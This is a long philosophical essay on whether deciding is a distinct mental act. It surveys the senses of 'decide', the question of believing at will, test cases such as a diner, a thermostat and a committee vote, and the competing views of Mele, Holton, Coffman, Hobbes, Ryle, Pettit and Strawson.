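# What a decision is: whether deciding is a distinct mental act, and why the concept is hard to define

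## What is called a decision

In everyday use, to decide is to settle a question about what to do or think. People decide to change jobs, decide which film to watch and decide that a price is too high. Courts decide cases, and company boards decide to close factories. Philosophers study deciding as part of the theory of action, which is about how what people do differs from what merely happens to them. Economists and statisticians build mathematical models of how a chooser ought to decide. Psychologists and neuroscientists look for the process in behaviour and the brain, and lawyers often have to establish who decided what, and when.

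Most people use the word easily, but these fields share no definition of it. In *What is a decision?*, Powell (2026), who has spent his career building mathematical models for better decisions, calls the lack of an accepted definition astonishing. He counts five uses of the noun: the information that a controller controls; a choice from a set of alternatives; the alternative chosen; a commitment, as opposed to a plan that may not be carried out; and the outcome of a contest or judgment, such as an election result or a court's opinion. He reports finding no definition even in the writings of Daniel Kahneman, a Nobel laureate who studied how people decide.

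Samuel Eilon, whom Powell quotes, made this complaint about books on management and decision theory as early as 1969. *Informatics Perspectives on Decision Taking* (Bergstra, 2011), a computer scientist's attempt to build a definition from scratch, makes the same complaint about research papers on decision making, most of whose writers take the phrase for granted. *Defining decisions in studies of visualization and human centered AI* (Jessica, 2023) extends it to experiments on people who decide with the help of an AI model's predictions. Jessica could find no clear structure common to the tasks that researchers classify as decision-making.

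Many useful words have no definition, so the lack of one for "decision" proves little by itself. It matters more here because speakers also hesitate over whether particular cases count as decisions, and because some philosophers doubt that the word refers to anything people do.

### Deciding to, deciding that, deciding whether

Decisions are hard to define partly because of the grammar of *decide*. Merriam-Webster's entry separates selecting a course of action ("decided to go") from drawing a conclusion from evidence ("They decided that he was right"). Someone who decides to sell the car has made a practical decision. They now have an intention, the state of being settled on doing something, which guides later planning and action. If they decide instead that the car isn't worth repairing, they have settled what is true, and the result is a belief.

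Deciding whether something is so ends in a belief, while deciding whether to do something ends in an intention. A person deciding whether her car will last the winter will form a belief, and a person deciding whether to sell it will form an intention. Hieronymi (2004), in *Controlling Attitudes*, gives everyday examples of the first kind, such as deciding whether one can make it to the cinema on time, whether a product is fairly priced, or whether it is likely to rain. In practice the two kinds often occur together, and an owner who decides that her car won't last the winter has often nearly decided to sell it. But she may still keep it out of fondness, in which case she has formed the belief without deciding to sell.

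### Why nobody can simply decide to believe

People have much less freedom in deciding that something is true than in deciding to act. A person can raise a hand on a whim but cannot believe on a whim that Clark Gable is President of the United States, which is one of Hieronymi's examples.

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in "Deciding to Believe" (1973) that believing at will is impossible for any believer, not just for humans, because beliefs aim at truth. People can't blush at will either, but it's easy to imagine people who could. If someone could acquire a belief at will, she would know that she could acquire it whether or not it was true. Beforehand, she could hardly think of what she was about to produce as a belief, since a belief purports to represent reality. Afterwards, she would have to consider it true while knowing that she had acquired it regardless of whether it was.

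*Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011), a handout for a university course on the norms of belief, treats the before and the after as separate arguments and finds gaps in both. For instance, someone might claim only the power to break ties when the evidence leaves a matter open, which is much weaker than a power to believe something regardless of whether it is true. A better-known objection comes from Jonathan Bennett, who imagined a community called Credam. Its members occasionally will themselves into a belief for which they already have some evidence, and then forget that they did so. Each of them can know that this happens from time to time without ever recognizing a current belief as one they willed.

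Hieronymi accepts that Credam defeats the argument as Williams gave it, but she still thinks his conclusion is right. Her explanation distinguishes reasons for thinking something true from reasons for wanting to believe it. Suppose that your life depends on testifying convincingly that the butler is innocent, and that you are a terrible liar. You have an excellent reason to want to believe he is innocent. But finding that reason convincing only leaves you believing that the belief would be useful, and you may still think he did it. You could perhaps bring the belief about indirectly, with a hypothetical pill for example, but that would be managing your own mind from outside, as you might make yourself blush by arranging to be embarrassed. Hieronymi also argues that we can no more intend at will than believe at will, which is a difficulty for the view that forming an intention is an ordinary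 action.

### What deciding is next to

Practical decisions are closely related to several other states and acts, and a story in Kriegel's *Conative Phenomenology* includes most of them. Jimmy is in Bolivia, where someone offers him a piece of cake. He wants it. He remembers that he has three weeks to get into shape for the beach, but he also wonders when he will next have the chance to try Bolivian cake. He deliberates for a while, decides to try it, reaches for it and eats it.

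Jimmy wants the cake from the start and still wants it while he is leaning towards refusing it, so wanting can't be the same as deciding. Kriegel explains the difference in terms of commitment. A desire presents the cake as good provided that nothing overrides it, while a decision presents eating it as good all things considered.

Deliberation is weighing considerations for and against options before the matter is settled. Jimmy could deliberate for an hour and leave the table without deciding anything. It is less clear whether someone can decide without deliberating. Bergstra says they can, as long as they were undecided beforehand, however briefly.

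Judging an option best is also different from deciding on it, though it looks closer to deciding than either of these. A smoker may judge that it would be best to stop tonight and still decide to buy another packet. Philosophers call this weakness akrasia, but not all of them think it happens. Shepherd (2014) notes in *Deciding as Intentional Action* that Richard Hare held that nobody intentionally acts against their own judgment of what is best. Even if Hare was right, the judgment and the decision could still be two different things that always agree.

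Bergstra (2012) argues in *Decision Taking as a Service* that choosing and deciding merely overlap, though many speakers treat them as the same thing. A quiz contestant who guesses answer B has chosen from a list of options, but Bergstra doesn't count a guess as a decision. Conversely, a tenant with one flat on offer may decide to take it without choosing, if the only alternative she considered was to leave the matter open for now. Bergstra also claims that most decisions aren't choices at all, which goes well beyond ordinary usage.

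A decision is an event, whereas an intention is a state that lasts. Someone who decides in March to visit Paris in July spends the spring intending to go. People also have intentions that they never decided on. A commuter who gets off at her usual stop intends to get off there, though she never considered where to get off.

Acting is the easiest thing to separate from deciding. In a comment on Kriegel's story, Josh Weisberg imagines deciding to go to Paris, buying the tickets and then cancelling because he hears that the food is awful. Kriegel replies that Weisberg did decide and later changed his mind, which is surely the natural answer. Sometimes a decision calls for no bodily action. Shepherd recalls the basketball player Magic Johnson, who had an open shot with six seconds left in the 1987 NBA Finals and decided not to take it.

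### Six test cases

Jimmy is an easy case, because everything that anyone associates with deciding is there. The following six vary the ingredients.

- **The diner** reads the menu, hesitates between the fish and the stew, and orders the stew.
- **The driver** sees a traffic light turn red and brakes.
- **The man in the shower** got up and stepped into it as he does every morning, with his mind on something else.
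- **The shopper** wants a tin of tomatoes, finds two identical tins within reach, and takes one.
- **The committee** votes by seven to four to close a branch library, and its secretary writes the result into the minutes.
- **The thermostat** switches on the heating when the room gets too cold.

No one disputes that the diner makes a decision. She thinks carefully about the different possibilities and chooses one of them, which is how the Oxford Learner's Dictionaries entry defines *decide*.

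Most people would say that the thermostat doesn't decide anything, or that it decides only in a figurative sense. That figurative use is common. Merriam-Webster also defines "decide" as fixing an outcome, with the example of a car balanced on its rear wheels while "the hand of gravity decides my fate". Engineers use the word literally. For Powell, a computer can make decisions, and any method of making them counts, including a fixed rule that maps information to an output. By that standard, the thermostat seems to make decisions too.

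People hesitate over whether the driver and the man in the shower made decisions. If asked whether she decided to brake, the driver may well say that the light was red, as if the question were slightly odd. If she had been late and tempted to go through, she would more readily say that she decided to stop. Weisberg raised a similar case against Kriegel. He eats Cheerios on Saturdays out of habit, and would have eaten corn flakes if that box had been easier to grab, but he would still say that he decided on the Cheerios. Kriegel admitted that he wasn't sure what to say. He considered denying that mindless decisions are decisions, didn't like that option, and leaned towards counting them. If a philosopher with a worked-out account of deciding is unsure about this case, ordinary usage probably doesn't settle what counts as a decision.

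The tins raise a different difficulty. The shopper is paying attention and has two options in front of her, but she has no reason to prefer either. The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called this picking. They contrasted it with choosing, which Sunstein, in *Picking vs. Choosing*, explains as deciding on the basis of reasons. The shopper did decide to buy tomatoes, but many people would have no clear answer if asked whether she also decided on this tin, even though nobody else selected it.

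When a committee votes to close a library, most people would say that the committee decided to close it. It is less clear whether the members who voted against the closure also decided on it. It is also unclear whether the decision happened when the hands went up, when the chair announced the count, or when the minutes went out. Bergstra counts a vote as a group decision only if the members vote openly in a clear role, can foresee the effect of what they do, and trigger action by publishing the result. Some boardroom votes meet these conditions, but national elections do not, because he thinks a large electorate has no intention that anyone could attribute to it.

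Speakers also differ in which cases they hesitate to call decisions. *What Counts as a Choice?* reports five studies in which people in American settings were more likely than people in Indian settings to construe behaviour as a choice, in both mundane and important matters. The studies concern the word "choice", so they bear only indirectly on "decision", but they give us reason not to assume that everyone would judge the six cases as one group does.

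### Four views and what divides them

Four views of deciding compete to make sense of such cases.

On the **mental-act view**, deciding is the momentary mental action of forming an intention. Alfred Mele, whom Shepherd quotes, writes that to decide to do something is "to form—actively—an intention" to do it.

On the **no-separate-act view**, "decision" refers to the end of deliberation, the arrival of an intention, or an aspect of the action, rather than to a further act. Wayne Wu, whom Shepherd also quotes, is open to this view when he describes deciding as "the automatic culmination of an extended action".

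On the **selection view**, a decision is the selection of one option from a set, whatever happens in the chooser's mind. The Cognitive Atlas, a catalogue of concepts in cognitive science, comes close to this view by defining *decision making* as "the deliberate selection of a single alternative amongst multiple alternatives", though "deliberate" adds a psychological condition.

On the **public-commitment view**, a decision is something an agent takes in a role, producing a recorded outcome that others act on. *Decision Taking for Selling Thread Startup* (2012) adds that the agent must have explicit intentions and an expectation of how the decision will help realise them.

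Philosophers disagree most sharply over whether deciding is an act at all. PhilPapers, an index of philosophical research, lists this among the open questions about decisions, along with whether decisions reduce to other kinds of mental states or events. A diner weighs the fish against the stew, and a little later she intends to order the stew. Defenders of the mental-act view hold that she did something in between. Their opponents reply that the end of her weighing consisted in her intending to order the stew, and that she performed no further act.

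If deciding is an act, it should happen at a particular time, but the diner may be unable to say whether she had decided before the waiter arrived. Bergstra quotes one writer on executives who finds it hard to pinpoint when a decision is reached, because agreement so often emerges during discussion. Bergstra also cites another writer who insists that there is a unique moment of decision. A committee's minutes give the date of the meeting, but they don't show when any member made up their mind.

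The views also differ on whether a decision must be mental. The mental-act view requires a mind that forms the intention, which rules out the thermostat and makes the committee hard to classify. The selection view doesn't require a mind. The public-commitment view requires an agent with intentions, but the decision consists of what the agent does in an official role and the record that results, so a private resolution that nobody hears of doesn't count.

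Perhaps the word "decision" has several meanings. Powell's five uses suggest this, as does the ambiguity Bergstra discusses at length between the act of deciding and its result, which a secretary can file or a court can overturn. Bergstra uses "decision" only for the act and calls the result a "decision outcome". If the word has several meanings, the public-commitment view could be right about committees and the mental-act view right about diners, without conflict. The mental-act view would still conflict with the no-separate-act view, because both are about the diner and use "decide" in the same sense.

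## The view that deciding is a mental act of its own

On the mental-act view, the diner herself brings about the change from weighing the fish against the stew to intending to order the stew. Shepherd attributes versions of this view to philosophers including Harry Frankfurt, Robert Kane, John Searle and Randolph Clarke. Alfred Mele has defended it for more than twenty years, and his publications include "Deciding to Act" (2000) and the chapter "Are Practical Decisions Mental Actions?" (2023).

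### How Mele describes the act

In *Deciding*, Mele (2003) distinguishes deciding, which is actively forming an intention, from passively acquiring one. On his account, a person who decides is first uncertain what to do. He writes in *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism* (2018), "Where there is no uncertainty, we make no decisions." His example is arriving at his office one morning and unlocking the door without being unsure what to do. He intended to unlock it, but he had acquired that intention passively, by which he means only that he did nothing to form it.

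Mele can treat two of the cases that ordinary speakers hesitate over the same way he treats the office door. The man in the shower intended to step into it but was never unsure whether to, so he didn't decide to. Likewise, the driver who brakes at a red light as a matter of course doesn't decide to stop. If she was late and tempted to drive through, she may well have been unsure for a moment, and then she could decide to stop. This account fits how people talk about the driver rather well, but it fits Weisberg's Saturday Cheerios badly, since he eats them out of habit and still says he decided on them.

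Mele distinguishes deciding from deliberating because reasoning about what to do usually takes time and deciding doesn't. The diner can deliberate for five minutes, take a phone call and deliberate for five more, but she can't be halfway through deciding on the stew, in Mele's sense of the word. Her decision may be based on her reasoning without being the final part of it.

According to Mele, the diner's deciding on the stew consists only in forming the intention to order it. The intention is not a later result of the decision but, in a passage that Shepherd quotes, "arises in that momentary intention-forming action, not after it." If there were a gap, the diner would for a time have decided to order the stew without yet intending to, and it's hard to see what that could mean.

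A longer gap may separate the decision from the action. Mele calls a decision proximal if it is about what to do right away, such as answering a knock at the door, and distal if it is about what to do later, such as writing a blurb for a friend's book tomorrow. Someone who decides today to write the blurb tomorrow has finished deciding, even if they never write it.

The uncertainty in this account is about what to do, and a person can have it while being quite sure what she will do. Hieronymi's draft paper *Prediction and Decision* (2026) begins by distinguishing predicting that you will lose a match from deciding to throw it. Either way you expect to lose, but you predict it on evidence that your opponent is better, and you decide it for reasons you think count in favour of losing. Hieronymi then imagines a friend who knows you well and is confident that you will adopt a child. You trust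 your friend, so you are confident too. But the matter is momentous, you don't yet see the reasons as your friend expects you to, and you haven't decided.

In her stranger example, neuroscientists have put a chip in your brain. They tell you that they will send you for a walk at lunchtime, and you believe them. To make you walk intentionally, and not just move your legs, they still have to make you decide to walk. You can believe that you will decide to walk without having decided to. Coffman (2022), in *Unsettledness and the intentionality of practical decisions*, prefers "unsettled" to "uncertain" for much the same reason, since "uncertain" suggests that the right belief would be enough to end the condition.

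Hieronymi's examples make it hard to treat a decision as a kind of forecast about oneself, but they provide less support for Mele's claim that deciding is a separate act. Hieronymi describes deciding as settling the question of whether to do something, for reasons that one takes to bear on it. Someone could accept this description and still deny that settling the question takes any act beyond coming to an answer.

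### Choosing without knowing what is best

Perhaps people don't need a separate act of deciding, and just weigh the considerations and intend whatever comes out ahead. Thomas Hobbes thought something like this. Holton (2009), in *Free Will V*, a set of lecture notes on moral psychology, quotes Hobbes's comparison of a man to a pair of scales. The considerations are the weights, the will is the way the scales tip, and the man has nothing left to do once the weights are on.

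Richard Holton argues in *The Act of Choice* (2006) that weighing the options very often doesn't settle which one to take. He says "choice" where most writers say "decision", and he claims that choice is an action, that a person's prior beliefs and desires don't determine it, and that once the question of what to do has come up, a person typically has to choose in order to act.

In his lecture notes, he explains why he needs this answer. Suppose that people always reached a judgement about which option is best. If the intention came with the judgement, they would have no use for a further act of choosing. If it didn't, the power to choose would look like a liability, since it would only allow them to depart from what they thought best. People with intentions do better than people without them, but this doesn't explain why they need to choose, because they could get the same benefit by forming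 intentions automatically from their beliefs and desires.

Holton thinks that people need to choose because finding out which option is best takes more time and thought than they usually have. For example, someone who has seen three flats that all look good may have only an hour to make an offer on one. One of them may be the best, but she won't know which within the hour. She still deliberates, but she has to choose what to do without having formed a belief about which flat is best.

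She can't rank the flats objectively, and Holton argues that she has no ranking of her own to consult either. Believing that a flat is good enough doesn't settle which one to take, because all three may be good enough. Holton also argues that treating choosing as an act doesn't lead to an infinite regress in which each choice requires an earlier one, because not every act comes from a choice. Habitual acts don't, and acts of choosing usually don't either.

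He also argues that the judgement often comes after the choice. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, people looking at a row of identical objects tended to judge the one on the far right to be the best. Holton finds it more plausible that they tended to choose the object on the right and then inferred that it must be the best. No choice in that experiment could be better than another, but experienced fire-fighters and nurses in neonatal wards often make good choices without any insight into how they make them.

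The nurse may have had an unconscious belief about what was best all along. Holton grants that this sometimes happens, but judging an option best requires comparing it with the others, and he doubts that unconscious beliefs are usually connected well enough with a person's other beliefs for that. Often the person may have only an unconscious leaning towards one option, which falls short of a belief.

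If Holton is right, the scales are a poor model, because people regularly come to intend something without having judged it best. That is an important result, but I don't think it shows that deciding is an act. If a trained but hidden skill leads the nurse to the right treatment, an opponent can say that the skill produced her intention and that she did nothing further to form it. Holton also allows that a tentative choice may change a person's judgement, and that the new judgement may strengthen the choice and then be changed by it again, so that it may be vague exactly when the person chose. Mele's account could perhaps accommodate a vague moment, but a gradual back-and-forth doesn't look much like a momentary act.

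### Identical tins

A shopper facing two identical tins of tomatoes has a simpler problem than the flat-hunter, because she knows the tins are equally good. Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser discuss such cases in "Picking and Choosing" (Social Research, 1977). By their definition, which Sunstein quotes, someone chooses between alternatives only when the act of taking one "is determined by the differences in one's preferences over them". Someone who has no preference between the alternatives can only pick.

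Ullmann-Margalit later gave the example of a bowl of candies that you believe are identical, from which you may take only one. You prefer taking one to taking none, so your preferences settle that you will take a candy, but not which one.

The shopper does eventually take a tin, though, and defenders of the mental-act view say that when her reasons don't favour any one tin, she settles the matter by deciding. On Mele's account, whether she decides depends on what happens in her mind. She doesn't decide on a tin if she reaches out without wondering which to take. If she hesitates between them, she is unsettled about which to take, and she may end her hesitation by an act of deciding.

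Ties are clean cases because no hidden judgement could explain the selection. But a slight bias towards the right hand could explain the shopper's selection just as well as an act of deciding could. So I take ties to show that preferences and judgements can't explain every selection, but that isn't yet a reason to believe in an act of deciding.

Picking is also easy to confuse with other ways of breaking a tie. In *The Concept of Picking*, Stone distinguishes it from following a brute desire, acting on a hunch and tossing a coin. The shopper has a preference if she suddenly fancies the left-hand tin, and she leaves the selection to something outside her if she tosses a coin. Stone concludes that picking and choosing call for different kinds of justification, and that each is as desirable as the other in the right circumstances.

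Holton worries that ties make choosing look like mere picking, so he relies on limited information instead. On his account, people pick when they know that they are in effect using a random process. The flat-hunter doesn't know whether her leaning towards the second flat is random or reflects something she noticed about the damp, so she is choosing rather than picking.

### Deciding against one's better judgement

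People facing ties or hurried choices decide without judging which option is best, whereas in akrasia they make that judgement and go against it. The smoker's decision to buy another packet therefore can't be the same thing as his judgement that it would be best to stop. R. Jay Wallace, whom *Receptivity and the Will* (2009) quotes, thinks people can go against their judgement because they can stand back from any desire, including their desire to do what they ought. He calls this "a hazardous by-product" of the capacity for self-determination that makes rational agency possible. Holton similarly thinks that people have the capacity to choose because they so often don't know what is best, and that they can still use it when they do know.

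The smoker can also fail later. Suppose he decides on Sunday to stop, but on Tuesday he talks himself into thinking that one more packet would be fine. When he buys it, he is doing what he now judges best, so he isn't akratic, but he has still given up on his resolution too readily. Holton reserves the term "weakness of will" for this failure in *Bibliography*, a page of abstracts of his work. To describe the failure, one has to mention what the smoker resolved on Sunday as well as what he judged best.

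Both stories are a problem for the view that deciding is judging what is best. They are less of a problem for the view that the smoker came to intend to buy the cigarettes just because he wanted them most, and Mele himself allows that people can acquire intentions passively. For the smoker's story to support the mental-act view, he must have been unsure at the kiosk whether to give in, and then settled on buying. Many people will recognize that experience, but they may disagree about whether the settling was something they did.

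### Blame for what never happened

People hold each other responsible for their decisions, but generally not for things that merely happen in them. Wallace, whom Shepherd quotes, contrasts finding that one wants some chocolate cake very much with resolving to eat a piece. He thinks this contrast marks the line between the passive and the active in our mental lives. Gary Watson goes further and holds that a human being who never decided anything would be an agent only in a truncated sense.

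Thomas Pink gives decisions an even larger role. He identifies the will with "a capacity for decision-making or intention formation", and Shepherd groups him with the writers on free will for whom decisions are of central importance. As Derk Pereboom explains, these writers share the view that responsibility is a matter of control and that people have the relevant control primarily over what they decide. A person can lose control of her actions if, for example, her leg gives way or her train doesn't run. On this view, her control over her actions depends on her control over her decisions.

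Coffman (2021), in *Blameworthiness, Willings, and Practical Decisions*, argues that someone can be to blame without even beginning to try to act. An assassin shoots, but a bird flies into the path of the bullet. He is no less to blame than if he had killed his target. Now suppose that he intends to shoot immediately, but a neurosurgeon has secretly altered his brain so that the intention never leads to an attempt. Coffman thinks he is still no less to blame. So the blame can't be for the killing or for beginning to try.

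Michael Zimmerman took the case back another step by imagining that the assassin sneezes just as he is about to decide, and so never decides. If the bird makes no difference to the assassin's guilt, Zimmerman couldn't see how the sneeze could. Coffman thinks it can, because the sneeze leaves the assassin unsettled about whether to shoot, and he might never settle on shooting. According to Coffman, a man who has actively settled on killing an enemy is at least a bit more to blame than he would be if he were still making up his mind.

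That seems right to me, but it compares someone who has actively settled on killing with someone who hasn't settled at all. The relevant comparison for the mental-act view is with someone who came to have the same intention passively. A man's hatred might grow over a winter until he intends to kill his enemy, without his ever having been unsure and then deciding. I doubt we would blame him less than someone who decided to kill. If we wouldn't, we may be blaming both for what they intend, and not for an act of forming the intention. Coffman cites Peter Graham, who holds that someone deserves no blame for an action beyond the blame she deserves for having the intention she has.

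So together the arguments work well against the view that deciding is just judging what is best, but less well against someone who accepts that intentions are distinct from judgements and denies only that people form them by an act. To answer that opponent, those who think deciding is a distinct mental act have to explain what makes it something people do, and do intentionally.

### What makes deciding intentional

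Most intentional actions match an intention that the agent already has. When Magic Johnson drove to the basket, he intended to shoot a hook shot, and that intention guided the shot. Deciding usually can't work like that, because if the diner already intended to decide on the stew, it's hard to see what she would have left to decide.

Mele therefore appeals to a more general intention, the intention to decide what to do. The diner intends to decide what to order, and acquiring this intention can trigger her act of deciding on the stew. The act is intentional partly because of the intention behind it, even though that intention didn't favour either dish. (Shepherd points out that it is unclear how so open-ended an intention could give her control over what she decides. He thinks the problem can be solved, but left unsolved it would favour the view that deciding is not an act.)

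It follows that people can do something intentionally without having intended to do that very thing. Mele (2021), in *Deciding: How Special Is It?*, accepts this and says that some other kinds of action are like deciding in this respect. He also finds that deciding to do a particular thing differs from other basic actions because it isn't something people try to do. Someone who raises a finger has tried to raise it and succeeded. People try to decide what to do, and they may try to get themselves to decide on something, for example by asking a friend to talk them into it, but nobody tries to decide to order the stew.

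Hugh McCann thinks that deciding can be intentional without an earlier intention. As Shepherd reports his view, deciding is essentially intentional. When someone decides, she intends to decide, and to decide exactly as she does. This view has some appeal because it's hard to imagine someone deciding to sell her house without meaning to decide, though she could break a vase without meaning to. But McCann doesn't explain what makes deciding intentional, whereas Mele's appeal to an earlier intention at least offers an explanation.

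However, Mele doesn't think his explanation covers every case. He suggests that deciding may be the only thing people actually do intentionally without any relevant intention at work. He had earlier described a man, Al, who decides a minute before noon to toss a coin at noon and does not reopen the question. Al still has some motivation to hold on to the coin, and at noon he decides to hold it. He had no intention to decide what to do, because he thought he had already decided. Mele claims that a case like Al's is possible if a certain kind of libertarianism is true. Libertarianism here is the view that people act freely and that they couldn't if everything they did were physically determined. Mele doesn't think this kind of libertarianism is clearly impossible.

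Coffman replies that Al's case is impossible because someone can decide to do a thing only if, just beforehand, he was unsettled about whether to do it. Al had settled on tossing the coin and hadn't reopened the matter. He could lose his intention to toss it and find himself with an intention to hold it, but he would have acquired the new intention passively, and so changed his mind without deciding anything.

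Coffman also argues that there is always an earlier intention. A person faces the question of which of two things to have only if she is already committed to having one of them. Suppose you want a single piece of fruit, and you see an apple and a banana. You form an intention to eat one or the other, and forming it triggers your decision to eat the banana. That earlier intention doesn't involve the concept of deciding. Coffman counts this as an advantage over an intention to decide, which requires that concept, because he thinks a toddler can decide what to wear before she has it. According to research he cites, children typically acquire the concept between the ages of four and six.

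When the diner is torn between the fish and the stew, Mele and Coffman give nearly the same account of her choice. Mele says that her intention to decide what to order leads her to decide on the stew. Coffman says that an intention to order one dish or the other is enough. Both think that she herself forms the intention to order the stew, and that she does so intentionally because of something she already intended.

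Suppose instead that she settles on the fish, closes the menu and talks about something else, but orders the stew when the waiter arrives. If her case is like Al's, Mele can say that she decided on the stew at that moment, without any intention to decide. Coffman's answer would depend on whether she hesitated. If the waiter's arrival made her wonder again, even for a second, she was unsettled, and her intention to order one of the two dishes played a part in her decision. If she didn't hesitate, on his account she didn't decide on the stew.

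Many people would probably say that she decided on the stew at the last minute, whether or not she hesitated, so Coffman has to correct ordinary speech here. His definition is also narrow because it requires a person to feel unsettled about what to do. *Mental actions*, a post on a philosophy blog, attributes the turns of a wandering mind to unconscious decisions to redirect attention, which wouldn't be decisions by Coffman's definition. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* (2026), a psychology paper, uses "mental action" even more broadly, so that revising or withholding an intention can count.

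I think Mele has the harder problem. He wrote that we make no decisions where there is no uncertainty, and Al was not uncertain. Mele must therefore either drop that principle or stop counting Al's case as a decision. Without the principle, he needs another way to distinguish the diner who decides on the stew at the last minute from one who merely finds that she now intends to order it. Both intended to order the fish, both now intend to order the stew, and neither hesitated. Mele would say that only the first formed the new intention actively, but it isn't clear what that difference consists of when neither was uncertain.

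## The view that deciding is not a separate act

Philosophers who think deciding is not a separate act doubt that the diner's actively forming a new intention differs from her merely finding that she has one. In their view, she weighed the dishes and ordered the stew, and did nothing else in between. They disagree about what "decided" refers to here, and some allow exceptions.

### Hobbes and the last appetite

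Thomas Hobbes gave an early version of this view in *Leviathan* (1651). He describes deliberation as a series of alternating appetites and aversions, hopes and fears, in someone considering whether to do something. The series continues until she does it or gives it up as impossible. Hobbes calls the last appetite or aversion, immediately before the action or omission, the will. Suppose Jimmy, hesitating over the Bolivian cake, wants it, thinks of the beach, wants it again and reaches for it. On Hobbes's account, his second desire is his will because it comes last, though it is the same sort of state as the first.

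Hobbes does call the will an act, but he means the exercise of a capacity rather than the capacity itself. He didn't think people could choose which appetite would come last. He granted that a man can do a thing if he wills, but thought it absurd to say that a man can will if he wills.

Hobbes's account handles akrasia easily. The smoker thinks it best to stop, but his last appetite before reaching the till is for cigarettes, so he buys them voluntarily. The account has much more trouble with plans. For Hobbes, the will has to come immediately before the action, and someone who meant to do a thing and then didn't had only an inclination. Weisberg, in his story of the cancelled trip to Paris, would never have had the will to go. Kriegel's answer, that he decided and later changed his mind, is closer to how people talk. It also makes better sense of the tickets, because people don't usually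 spend hundreds of dollars on an inclination they expect to pass.

A modern opponent of the mental-act view can fix this by replacing the last appetite with an intention, which can last for months. She can keep the rest of Hobbes's account, in which the new state arises without the person doing anything further to produce it.

### Ryle's regress

Gilbert Ryle made the most famous objection to inner acts of will in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He was attacking the doctrine that a bodily movement is voluntary because a volition, an inner act of willing, caused it. He asked whether volitions are themselves voluntary. If they are, each one needs an earlier volition to make it so, and so on without end. If they aren't, it's hard to see how they could make anything else voluntary. Ryle added that nobody in ordinary life reports performing volitions or says how many they have performed.

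This argument is less damaging to the mental-act view than it looks, because Ryle distinguished volitions from making up one's mind. He treated making up one's mind as a familiar thing that people sometimes do, and he pointed out that most voluntary actions don't come out of indecision. Mele agrees, and gives the example of unlocking his office door without deciding to.

Ryle's question does apply to deciding itself, though. If the diner decides on the stew intentionally, something must make her deciding intentional. An earlier decision would start the regress. Mele avoids the regress by appealing instead to her intention to decide what to order, which she can acquire passively, just by being hungry and unsure. But Ryle's other alternative remains, because it isn't obvious how a passively acquired intention that isn't about the stew could make deciding on the stew something she does.

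### When the decision is the action

Philip Pettit avoids inner acts differently, by holding that many decisions are actions under another description, just as flipping a switch and lighting the room can be two descriptions of one event. Suppose a driver reaches a fork, hesitates and turns left. On Pettit's view, her turning left was her deciding, so people who say she decided to turn left needn't be reporting an earlier event.

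This version is attractive partly because it lets people keep saying that deciding is something they do. The driver did decide, and her deciding was her turning the wheel. Pettit denies only that she also performed a separate mental act a moment earlier. The view also explains why she may be unable to say when she decided, except by saying when she turned the wheel.

Deciding to do something can't always be the same event as doing it. If someone decides in March to visit Paris in July, nothing she does in March is the visit, and if she falls ill in June, the visit may never happen. It is therefore sensible to claim only that many decisions are identical to the actions decided on, but this leaves out decisions about the future, for which people have most use for intentions. Something happened to the traveller in March, and an opponent of the mental-act view has to say what it was.

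### "Decided" and "arrived"

One answer comes from the grammar of verbs. Zeno Vendler and Anthony Kenny sorted verbs by how the things they describe unfold in time. Walking and drawing a circle both take time, but walking can go on indefinitely, while someone who stops drawing halfway hasn't drawn a circle. Vendler called verbs like "draw a circle" accomplishments. He called verbs such as "arrive" and "reach the summit" achievements, because they mark a moment. A passenger who travels for three hours and arrives in Leeds doesn't perform a further act of arriving after the journey.

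Perhaps "decided" is like "arrived", and marks the end of deliberation without naming anything else the diner did. *How to understand mental actions*, a philosophy thesis inspired by this work on verbs, defends the closely related claim that deciding is "nothing over and above deliberative processes", just those processes coming to an end. According to the thesis, discussions of mental agency tend to assume instead that the mental act is a distinct event that occurs only after certain processes. The thesis classes deciding as an accomplishment, which makes it more like drawing a circle than like arriving. Closing the circle completes the drawing and isn't a separate effect of it.

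English usage gives some support to both comparisons. "She was deciding what to order when the waiter came" and "it took her ten minutes to decide what to order" both sound natural, and in both, deciding seems to take time, as drawing does. But "she was deciding to order the stew" sounds wrong. So people may disagree about whether deciding takes time partly because some have "deciding what to do" in mind and others, like Mele, have "deciding to do it".

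Still, the grammar shows more about when something happens than about whether someone made it happen. "Stop", like "arrive", marks a moment. A car stops when the driver brakes or when it runs out of petrol, but only in the first case does the driver stop it. Similarly, "decided" marks the end of deliberation, but doesn't show whether the diner ended it or it simply ended.

Deliberation can also end without a decision. Jimmy might get up from the table or fall asleep. A defender of the thesis must therefore specify the right kind of end, and the natural candidate is one that leaves the person settled on what to do. Holton's flat-hunter is a problem for this version, because she may have nothing left to weigh and still not have settled on a flat. She seems to have finished deliberating but not yet decided. The defender could reply that her deliberation isn't complete until she settles. But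 that makes settling part of deliberation by definition, and it leaves open the original question of whether settling is something she does.

### Strawson and the thought that just comes

In *Mental ballistics*, Galen Strawson (2003) thinks that very little of thinking is action, which gives a reason to think that people don't bring about the end of their deliberation. *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity* (Seli, 2017) lists what Strawson does count as action: setting one's mind at a problem, concentrating, keeping up one's attention, and blanking one's mind to let something come. After that, people wait. The process is ballistic, like the flight of a ball after it leaves the hand, and the resulting thought is not something they do.

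As an example, Strawson announces that he is going to think something, without yet knowing what, and that his thinking it will be a premeditated action. The thought that comes to him is "swifts live their lives on the wing". He says that setting himself to think of something was an action, but that he didn't control which thought came.

Strawson takes the same view of most decisions. The diner puts her mind to the menu, and her reasons give rise to an intention to order the stew. In a passage that Shepherd quotes, he writes that some people experience this as acting when it is "really just reflex; distinctively rational reflex, to be sure". By calling the reflex rational, he allows that thinking affects decisions and that they aren't random. The diner's reasons produce her decision much as the premises of an argument might lead her to its conclusion, and in neither case does she have to perform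 a further act.

Strawson allows that some decisions may involve "some sort of genuine action of positive commitment to the decision", either when the person reaches it or when she starts to act. A smoker who wavers all evening and finally resolves to stop might well be making such a commitment, and cases like his lead many people to think of deciding as an act.

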